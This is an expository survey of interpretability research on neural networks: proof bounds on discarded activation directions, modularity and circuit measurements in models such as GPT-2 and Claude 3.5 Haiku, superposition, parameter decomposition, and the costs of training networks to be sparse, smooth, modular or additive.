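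A proof that discards some directions of a layer's activations would have to limit both how far the activations extend along those directions and how sensitive the network's output is to them. Suppose someone keeps 5 directions of a 1,000-neuron layer, and the activations extend at most 0.01 along each of the other 995. The discarded parts then have a combined length of at most 0.01 × √995, or about 0.32. If the output is a probability that changes by at most 0.1 per unit in those directions, discarding them changes it by at most about 0.03. If it can change by 100 per unit, the bound is 32, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't change by more than 1. The compact proofs for small transformers had the same difficulty. Even a very dominant main pattern did not help when the proof could not limit how the small errors combined.

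Greenspan and colleagues have not yet produced such a guarantee for a trained network. They leave for future work a toy model in which the right ordering is known and a general method for extracting features at several scales from real networks. They expect rigorous results first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and acknowledge that these results may weaken in realistic settings or require too much computation for the largest models. The guarantee they consider reasonably achievable is also probabilistic, so it would exclude some unlikely combinations of discarded details that a strict worst-case bound would have to cover.

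In the meantime, they suggest disturbing the discarded directions and checking that the chosen behaviour stays within its tolerance. A failed check could quickly show that an ordering is wrong. A passed check is much weaker evidence that the ordering is right, because random disturbances can miss the harmful ones, as with adversarial examples. The 432-weight network from AlgZoo, which researchers have so far been unable to explain, would be a demanding first test.

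## Measurements of modularity and circuit size in large models

Low dimension limits how many directions a proof has to cover, and modularity would let the proof treat one part of the network at a time. If 100 neurons form ten groups of ten that don't interact, an exhaustive search for circuits has to try 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 subsets. Without the groups, it has to try 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The groups in a real network always interact somewhat. Researchers have tried to measure how much, from the weights alone and by counting the components that a network needs for a particular behaviour.

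### Clusters in the weight graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned image classifiers into graphs. Each neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in adjacent layers, with the absolute value of the weight between them as its strength. (For convolutional networks, each point is a channel, a set of neurons that look for the same pattern in different places.) An algorithm then divides the points into k clusters X₁, …, Xₖ, and the normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well they separate:

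n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ).

Here W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strengths of all connections at each of its neurons, so internal connections count twice. Suppose two clusters each have internal connections of total strength 9, and the connections between them have total strength 2. Each volume is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, here 10%.

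Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters. Assigning neurons to 12 equal clusters at random would give a share of about 92%. They compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement. The table converts their n-cuts into shares. "Pruned" means they removed 90% of the weights during further training, and dropout switches off random neurons during training.

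| Network and data | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% |

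Before training, the share was 85–87% for the fully connected networks and about 91% for the small convolutional ones, so training usually makes networks a little more modular. All six ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested separated into clusters better than nearly all of their 100 shuffled copies, so the effect is reliable, though small. Inception-V3 has the lowest share mainly because its designers built it from parallel branches, and its shuffled copies have shares almost as low. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The algorithm only approximates the best clustering, which is NP-hard to find, so better clusterings may exist.

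A further experiment casts doubt on whether the clusters correspond to meaningful parts. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and became no more clusterable. With 3,000 images, they memorised the labels, and after pruning the share was 72.9%, compared with 76.3% for shuffled copies. This difference is about as large as the one for real digits, although random labels have no natural parts for a network to separate.

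However, a task with two independent parts seems to produce better-separated clusters. When each image showed two digits side by side and the label was the last digit of their sum, the share in pruned networks was 70.5%, against 76.5% after shuffling. When both digits were the same and the label was that digit, the shares were 74.4% and 75.3%. But networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of lines did not separate better than networks trained on the lines alone, although they should have if each kind of input had its own region.

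### Clusters of weights and groups by function

The weight graph ignores the data and the signs of the weights. Suppose neurons a and b always have equal activations and a later neuron computes 10a − 10b. The graph shows two strong connections, but their combined effect is always zero. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 also changes the graph, and may change the clusters, without changing the network's outputs.

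Researchers can instead group neurons by function, recording which ones are active on the same inputs or which ones a behaviour depends on. These groups are based on observed inputs and may interact strongly on other inputs. By contrast, if the connections between two clusters are weak and activations stay within known limits, neither cluster can affect the other much on any input, and a proof can use that fact.

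Filan and colleagues studied only image classifiers. For language models, most of the evidence concerns function, and it comes from circuits.

### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

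In Wang and colleagues' account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, 18% of the model's total. To test it, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's difference.

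The 18% figure understates the circuit's size because Wang and colleagues removed only attention heads and left every multi-layer perceptron in place. These perceptrons hold about two-thirds of the weights in GPT-2's layers. The circuit also explains only one narrow behaviour on sentences that follow a few templates.

Removing all three name movers at once reduced the score difference by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. Eight of the circuit's 26 heads are backups of this kind. Measuring the name movers only by the effect of removing them would therefore suggest that they hardly mattered. If greedy removal tried the name movers first, it could discard them. It would then have to keep some of the backups, and would end with a different circuit for the same behaviour.

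Two more heads in the circuit lower the score of the correct name. Adding either head to a circuit can make its answers worse, so this model may not have the monotonicity that would guarantee a minimal circuit.

### Testing a circuit against random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. The strictest tests check whether the circuit does the task as well as the whole model, whether the rest of the model retains any information about the answer once the circuit is removed, and whether every connection in the circuit is necessary. Looser tests compare the circuit with randomly chosen ones to see whether it preserves the behaviour unusually well and whether removing it does unusual damage.

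Of the six published circuits tested, the two built into a model by hand matched the ideal. The four found in trained models, including the circuit for identifying indirect objects, met the criteria to varying degrees. So a trained model's circuits are at best approximately separate from the rest of the model.

Beating random circuits is a fairly weak test. A random set of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads has a 55% chance of containing none of the three name movers. A circuit can far outperform random circuits and still include many unnecessary heads.

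It can also be unclear which behaviour a circuit belongs to. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 connections between components when each perceptron layer counts as one component. Sun divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, ranked the connections by the effect of removing them for each type, and compared the rankings. With a loose standard of similarity (a rank correlation of 0.4), all 64 types shared one circuit. At 0.6 there were about five families, and near 1 every type had its own circuit.

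The model handled addition problems differently depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and this matched a difference in accuracy that could exceed 20 percentage points. This suggests that the model has several overlapping procedures for addition rather than one module. However, Sun removed one connection at a time, so connections with backups would look less important than they are. Sun also notes that the circuits people find can depend heavily on the performance measure and on how much error they allow.

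Faster circuit searches can cover larger models but offer weaker guarantees. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use regression instead of interventions to find which components' activations predict which others. On benchmarks with known circuits, their method was as accurate as leading methods and much faster, and it worked on models with up to 9 billion weights. They acknowledge that methods that directly optimise a circuit's faithfulness offer guarantees that theirs does not.

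### More features than neurons

A network may be modular even if its neurons and attention heads are not the modules. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) argued that a network can store more features than it has neurons if few of the features are active at once, which it called superposition, and showed that small trained networks do this.

Three features can share two neurons. Give each feature a direction in the plane of the neurons' activations, 120 degrees apart:

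v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. When each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, this interference affects only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature.

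Random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically have an overlap of only about 0.03, so the layer can represent far more than 1,000 features with little interference if few are active at once.

Superposition would hide modules from any analysis that treats individual neurons as the units. In the example, suppose feature 1 belongs to a part of the network that handles grammar, and features 2 and 3 belong to a part that handles arithmetic. The first neuron carries all three features, so whichever cluster it is assigned to, it has strong connections to the other, even if grammar and arithmetic never affect each other. High n-cuts are therefore weak evidence against modularity.

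Knowing the right directions does not fully solve the problem, because unrelated features can still appear connected. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this happens when a model's weights are rewritten as connections between features that share too few dimensions. In the paper's example, the direction that writes feature 1 and the direction that reads feature 2 have a product of −0.5, whether or not the network uses this connection. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. A complete list of connections would therefore greatly overstate how tangled the model's computation is.

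### The dispute over single neurons

Several studies from late 2026 question how much superposition there is. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the original examples of superposition. One was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to hide a car feature among dog neurons, but no later neuron reads out the combination. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements and found that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

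Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. A neuron pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata calls these figures rough and notes that they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to seemingly unrelated prompts, about John the Ripper (a password-cracking program) and about the writer of John's Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable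 neuron may still be a small part of a widely distributed computation.

Neurons that are easy to describe make better units for a circuit, but they don't make the circuit small. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons as sparse and predictable units. According to a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the chosen parts of each layer of one Qwen model, and its loss rose by just 2.9%. The reply applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

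The length of an explanation depends on the number of components a model uses rather than their share of the total, so by this measure larger models take more work to explain even as they become sparser. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives a lower estimate of current understanding than Cammarata does. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

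### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method assumes that superposition is real and replaces neurons with learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method uses a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, trained to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons using a large set of rarely active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

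The number of features is large even for a small model. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the transcoder for GPT-2 Small has 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 in total, or 16 per MLP neuron.

For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and draw a graph of how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. They then prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. A small fraction of the nodes therefore accounts for much of the explained behaviour, but a graph small enough to read loses a substantial part of the explanation.

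The transcoder doesn't reproduce the perceptrons exactly. When the largest transcoder replaced the perceptrons in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of a varied set of prompts. To make the graph match the original model on the prompt under study, the researchers add error terms that correct the difference. These terms have no description and no incoming connections, so influences can't be traced back past them. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended where it did, because the attention patterns are held fixed.

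Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged success themselves rather than measuring it with a test, and each graph covers one prompt. The results are good evidence that some computations in a large model pass through a manageable number of features. We can infer little from them about the other three-quarters of the prompts, where the computation may be more complex or the features may be wrong.

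### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weights into parts instead of using a substitute network. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the parts must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary on any one input. Because a part is a pattern of weights rather than a set of neurons, two parts can share the same neurons, as superposition would require.

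Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version of the decomposition method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Earlier versions had been used only on toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small. This seems to be the largest language model decomposed this way by late 2026, and it is about a hundredth the size of a small modern chatbot.

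The method writes each of the model's 24 weight matrices (excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices) as a sum of rank-1 pieces. A second network predicts how important each piece is for each token. Training requires the model's output to stay the same when the unimportant pieces are shrunk or removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to change the output most.

The stricter requirement counts two pieces as important if they can be removed together but not separately, like the components that cancelled in the toy XOR network. It also makes the method less likely to produce pieces that fit only a few inputs. When Braun and colleagues allowed from half to four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed.

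The decomposition used 9,972 of 38,912 available pieces. An average of 205 were important for any one token, or between eight and nine per matrix, although each matrix could have a rank of up to 768. Many pieces have recognisable roles. For example, one pair in the second layer's attention detects phrases such as "it is". Most attention pieces are spread over several heads, so an analysis by head would have split them up.

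This is probably the best evidence so far that a trained language model is modular in how it uses its weights, but the decomposition is far from exact:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

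The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it had the same loss as the reduced model. A model reduced to its important pieces performs no better than the original did after about a tenth of its training. The probability it typically assigns to the correct next token is 21–27% lower than that of the fully trained original.

The output changes much more in the worst case. Braun and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to shrink the supposedly unimportant pieces and measured the change in output by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. So each token depends on about 205 pieces only if the rest behave typically. A proof that ignored the other 9,800 pieces would also have to cover the damaging combinations, so it would guarantee almost nothing.

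Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable anyway. Their test is also harsher than those used on most circuits. A post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that the results cast some doubt on whether subnetworks found by other methods are faithful, since the damaging combinations were important for identifying the right pieces.

### The change of priorities at Anthropic

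On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old aim as splitting a model into interpretable components and working out how they interact to produce its behaviour. Doing this fully has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring what models compute but don't write down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

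These decisions are evidence about current methods, because both teams had expertise, computing power and access to large models, yet neither produced a complete explanation of one. Anyone who expects current tools to produce such an explanation soon has to explain why these teams did not.

The decisions are much weaker evidence about the networks themselves. Anthropic made its decision partly because safety work had become more urgent. Lindsey cites models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and recent incidents of unwanted behaviour that need investigation. This urgency would justify the change even if complete explanations were possible but slow.

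A search can also miss structure because it uses the wrong units. In the example with three features and two neurons, the features look mixed together when examined by neuron but separate when examined by direction, although the weights are the same. Other structure may exist but take too much computation to find, as with backdoors in logical formulas. Showing that a large model has no useful modular structure would require a lower bound on the size of every adequate explanation, in any units, and nobody has one for a trained language model.

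## Networks trained to have the structure

Measurements of ordinary networks can't show whether a missing structure is incompatible with good performance or whether nothing in training favored it. Researchers test this by imposing the structure during training and measuring how much performance drops. They can also check how much easier the network has become to explain.

### Weight-sparse transformers

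*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI language models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts with all the weights and keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

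The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a set loss with every other node fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model did not compensate for the removal, unlike the backup heads in GPT-2.

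The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to close only one list when it should close two. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The full model made this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is much better evidence for a circuit than a low loss on the examples used to find it.

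Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because GPUs do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers and handle scattered weights poorly. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse networks will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

For a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

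They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. With this method, researchers could avoid having to replace dense models, but it was tested on only two tasks, and the effect was weaker on the second.

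### Small circuits that are not the model's own

Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a less consistent advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. In a nonsense task, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

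In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong on them. Those circuits can't have captured how the model does the task.

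Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. The criticism may also apply less to the original results, because Drori got smaller circuits by setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that using averages is an imperfect test. The 16-fold difference is therefore good evidence that sparse models contain smaller sets of nodes that can do a task, but weaker evidence that they normally use those sets.

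In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule had to meet this standard reliably across ten samples of new text.

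In the OpenAI model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such description. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, which may have excluded some weights with a clear role. They also describe when a weight matters rather than what it computes.

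### Sparse activations

A less demanding option is to limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each perceptron layer to be active for any token. The model reached the same loss as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, so it needed eight times as many neurons.

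In a description test like the one Heap and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders, a language model correctly predicted whether a neuron would be active 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, where guessing gives 50%. For 14 of 15 word predictions, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability of the chosen word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits come from a similar removal test, which sets neurons to zero, so Drori's objection may apply to them too.

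Across 35 models, the loss was roughly proportional to M^(−0.038) K^(−0.015), where M is the relative width and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. This result is encouraging, but the models were tiny and were trained on children's stories, which are an easy kind of text.

### Enforced Lipschitz bounds

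Throughout training, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, as described in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They also removed layer normalisation and scaled down the attention scores. They replaced the sum of each block's input and output with a weighted average, in which the output has a weight of 1/N in a network of N layers. This average can't enlarge a change in the block's input if the block itself can't.

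On easy tasks, networks could be made smooth with little loss of performance. Two classifiers of CIFAR-10 images both reached about 45% accuracy, but one had a proved Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other a bound of 7,618.8. Fooling the first also took larger changes to the images. A transformer with 2 million weights and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text better than a public baseline, although the baseline may have been poorly tuned. In these cases, ordinary training seems to produce networks that aren't smooth only because it doesn't reward smoothness.

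On internet text, the bound reduced performance much more. A model with 145 million weights and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for a well-tuned baseline. Its typical probability for the correct token was about a sixth of the baseline's. With a bound of 10¹¹⁰, accuracy was 36.5%. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training data.

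The bound again combines every layer's worst case, so it doesn't prove that accurate language models must be so steep. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound and 148,480 in the baseline, so Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from its worst case. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from making smoothness provable in this way, and smoothness itself may reduce accuracy much less.

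### Training for modularity

Ordinary training does not favour placing related neurons together. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, point out that reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights. Their method gives each neuron a position in space, penalises long connections more than short ones, and swaps neurons during training to shorten connections. It produced visible modules on many simple tasks. Filan and colleagues penalised poor clustering directly, which made fully connected networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

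*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later applied the distance penalty to reinforcement learning. Such modules might not make circuits easier to find. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) considers whether grouping neurons by distance distorts the network and makes the search harder.

The largest experiment uses a mixture of experts, a transformer in which many small perceptrons (the experts) replace each large one and a router picks a few of them for each token. In a standard mixture of experts, a single document uses most of the experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead had the router pick 8 experts for each token from a pool shared by the whole document. The pool's size varied at random, and the model was given no topic labels for the documents.

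A modular model with 14 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy when restricted to the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, and about 3 points when restricted to 12.5%. A standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. With all experts available, the modular model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the standard one on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 points higher on the other. Coarse modularity therefore lowers performance only slightly at this scale, and standard training seems to fail to produce it only because nothing in that training rewards it.

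### Additive models

Some architectures make an explanation provably easy to compute. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

When used as a classifier, the network answers "yes" if the total is at least zero. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee this answer no matter how the other features vary within a chosen range. For a general network, finding the smallest such set can take exponentially many verification queries, each NP-hard.

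*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster method. Suppose the total is 5, and varying the four features can lower it by at most 1, 2, 2 and 5 respectively. The first three can all vary, because together they lower the total to 0 at worst, so fixing the fourth is enough. Greedy removal that started with the fourth feature would let it vary and then have to fix the other three.

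A verifier first examines each one-variable network to bound how far its feature can lower the total. The bounds only need to be tight enough to put the features in order. The method then sorts the features by that amount and uses binary search to find how many can vary, which takes about ten checks for 1,000 features. These proofs also catch errors people make when reading an additive model from plots, since a plot of sampled points can miss a narrow dip that would change the answer.

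Additive structure does not make every explanation easy. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove several exceptions:

- If the features are continuous and each has its own neural network, even checking a sufficient explanation is coNP-hard, because finding the lowest output of a one-variable network can be hard. The method above works in practice as long as these networks are small enough for a verifier.
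- Exact SHAP scores for a classifier are as hard to compute as counting the solutions of an NP problem. For features with only a few possible values, this becomes manageable if the model's coefficients have low precision.
- Deciding whether a feature ever matters is usually hard too. A feature that adds 0 or 1 to a whole-number total matters only if the others can add up to exactly −1, and deciding whether some choice of numbers reaches an exact total is NP-complete. With continuous features and smooth curves, the total can take every value between its extremes, and the question becomes easy.

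Additive structure also doesn't remove the impossibility result for complete and linear attributions, because the result's proof uses only sums of one-variable functions. A user can avoid this limitation by looking at each feature's curve instead of its attribution score.

Features in an additive model cannot interact, so the model can't compute XOR, for example. XOR requires the totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0) to be at least zero and the totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) to be negative, but in an additive model both pairs have the same sum. Combining simple models restores some flexibility but can make explanation hard again. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that ensembles of only two linear models are hard to explain, although small ensembles of decision trees are not.

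### Boolean networks built from formulas

In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) replace gradient descent with an algorithm that learns a logical formula from some rows of a truth table and then translates it into a ReLU network. At each stage, the algorithm estimates which inputs most often change the remaining error when flipped, and selects a few of them. A standard program for simplifying logic finds a short formula in those inputs. The algorithm combines it with the previous formulas using XOR, then repeats the process on the errors that remain.

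The translation is exact because, for inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) computes AND and a + b − 2 max(0, a + b − 1) computes XOR. The finished network therefore comes with a formula that is correct on every input, which no method in the earlier experiments could provide for a network trained in the ordinary way.

The formula always matches the network, but it may not match the function the network was supposed to learn. With B input bits, m stages and T observed rows, the error is at most a constant times

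√(m(B + log(m/δ))/T)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds if the remaining error at each stage depends on at most log₂ B bits and the algorithm identifies them correctly. For B = 32, that means five bits per stage.

Identifying the right bits can require a lot of data, because the algorithm compares rows that differ in a single bit, and random samples rarely contain such pairs. With 32 bits, a random sample needs about 930,000 rows to contain an expected 100 pairs for each bit. In experiments on synthetic tasks, the method beat ordinary networks of the same size in several settings with little data, but ordinary training did better in others.

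### Costs and gains

The studies hold different things fixed, so their costs do not share a common scale:

| Study | Imposed structure | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sparse weights | 100–1,000 times the computation | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Sparse activations | 8 times as many neurons per layer | Median circuit of 12 neurons |
| Newhouse and colleagues | Lipschitz bound of 10 | 21.2% accuracy instead of 39.4% | Proved limit on the whole network's slope |
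| Newhouse and colleagues | Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ | 4 times the training data | No useful limit |
| Wang and colleagues | Shared pools of experts | Up to 1.9 points of accuracy | A quarter of the experts can handle a subject |
| Bassan and colleagues | A separate network for each feature | No interactions between features | Provably smallest explanations |
| Ghoukasian and Kratsios | Network built from a formula | Boolean tasks only, with strict conditions for the error bound | Exact formula for the network |

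### Where the complexity goes

Imposing structure in one place may move complexity elsewhere. Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models a dense table with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in all, so that the sparse weights would not have to store how often one token follows another. They say this table has a very simple interpretation. The positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight.

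*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same project, argues that sparse weights guarantee few interactions between neurons, without the interference that superposition causes. But on harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that much wider models might separate these concepts.

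The sparse-activation model had simpler neurons but more of them. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. The dense layer was smaller but harder to interpret, which supports the view that ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because of compression.

Scaling down a classifier's outputs lowers its Lipschitz constant without making the classifier any simpler. Dividing all of its scores by 1,000, for example, makes the constant 1,000 times smaller, but the gaps between the scores shrink equally, so its answers are no harder to change. Newhouse and colleagues therefore limited the slope at every layer and did not shrink the final scores.

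Wang and colleagues' experts are still ordinary dense networks, and a quarter of them contain billions of weights. However, the groups of experts correspond to subjects such as mathematics, whereas experts in standard models specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. Grouping by subject helps someone find the relevant part of the model but does not explain what happens inside it.

In an additive model, the curves for single features can still be complex, which is why Bassan and colleagues check each curve with a verifier instead of sampling it. A Boolean network's formula can also become very long. Its stages are joined by XOR, so any one of them can reverse the answer, and a reader may have to follow them all. Ghoukasian and Kratsios guarantee only that each small group of neurons computes a known logical operation, not that every neuron has a meaning of its own.

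Gao and colleagues expect that explanations as detailed as theirs would become extremely large for complex behaviour in more capable models, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that such models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case training could not produce a short explanation without changing how the model does those tasks.
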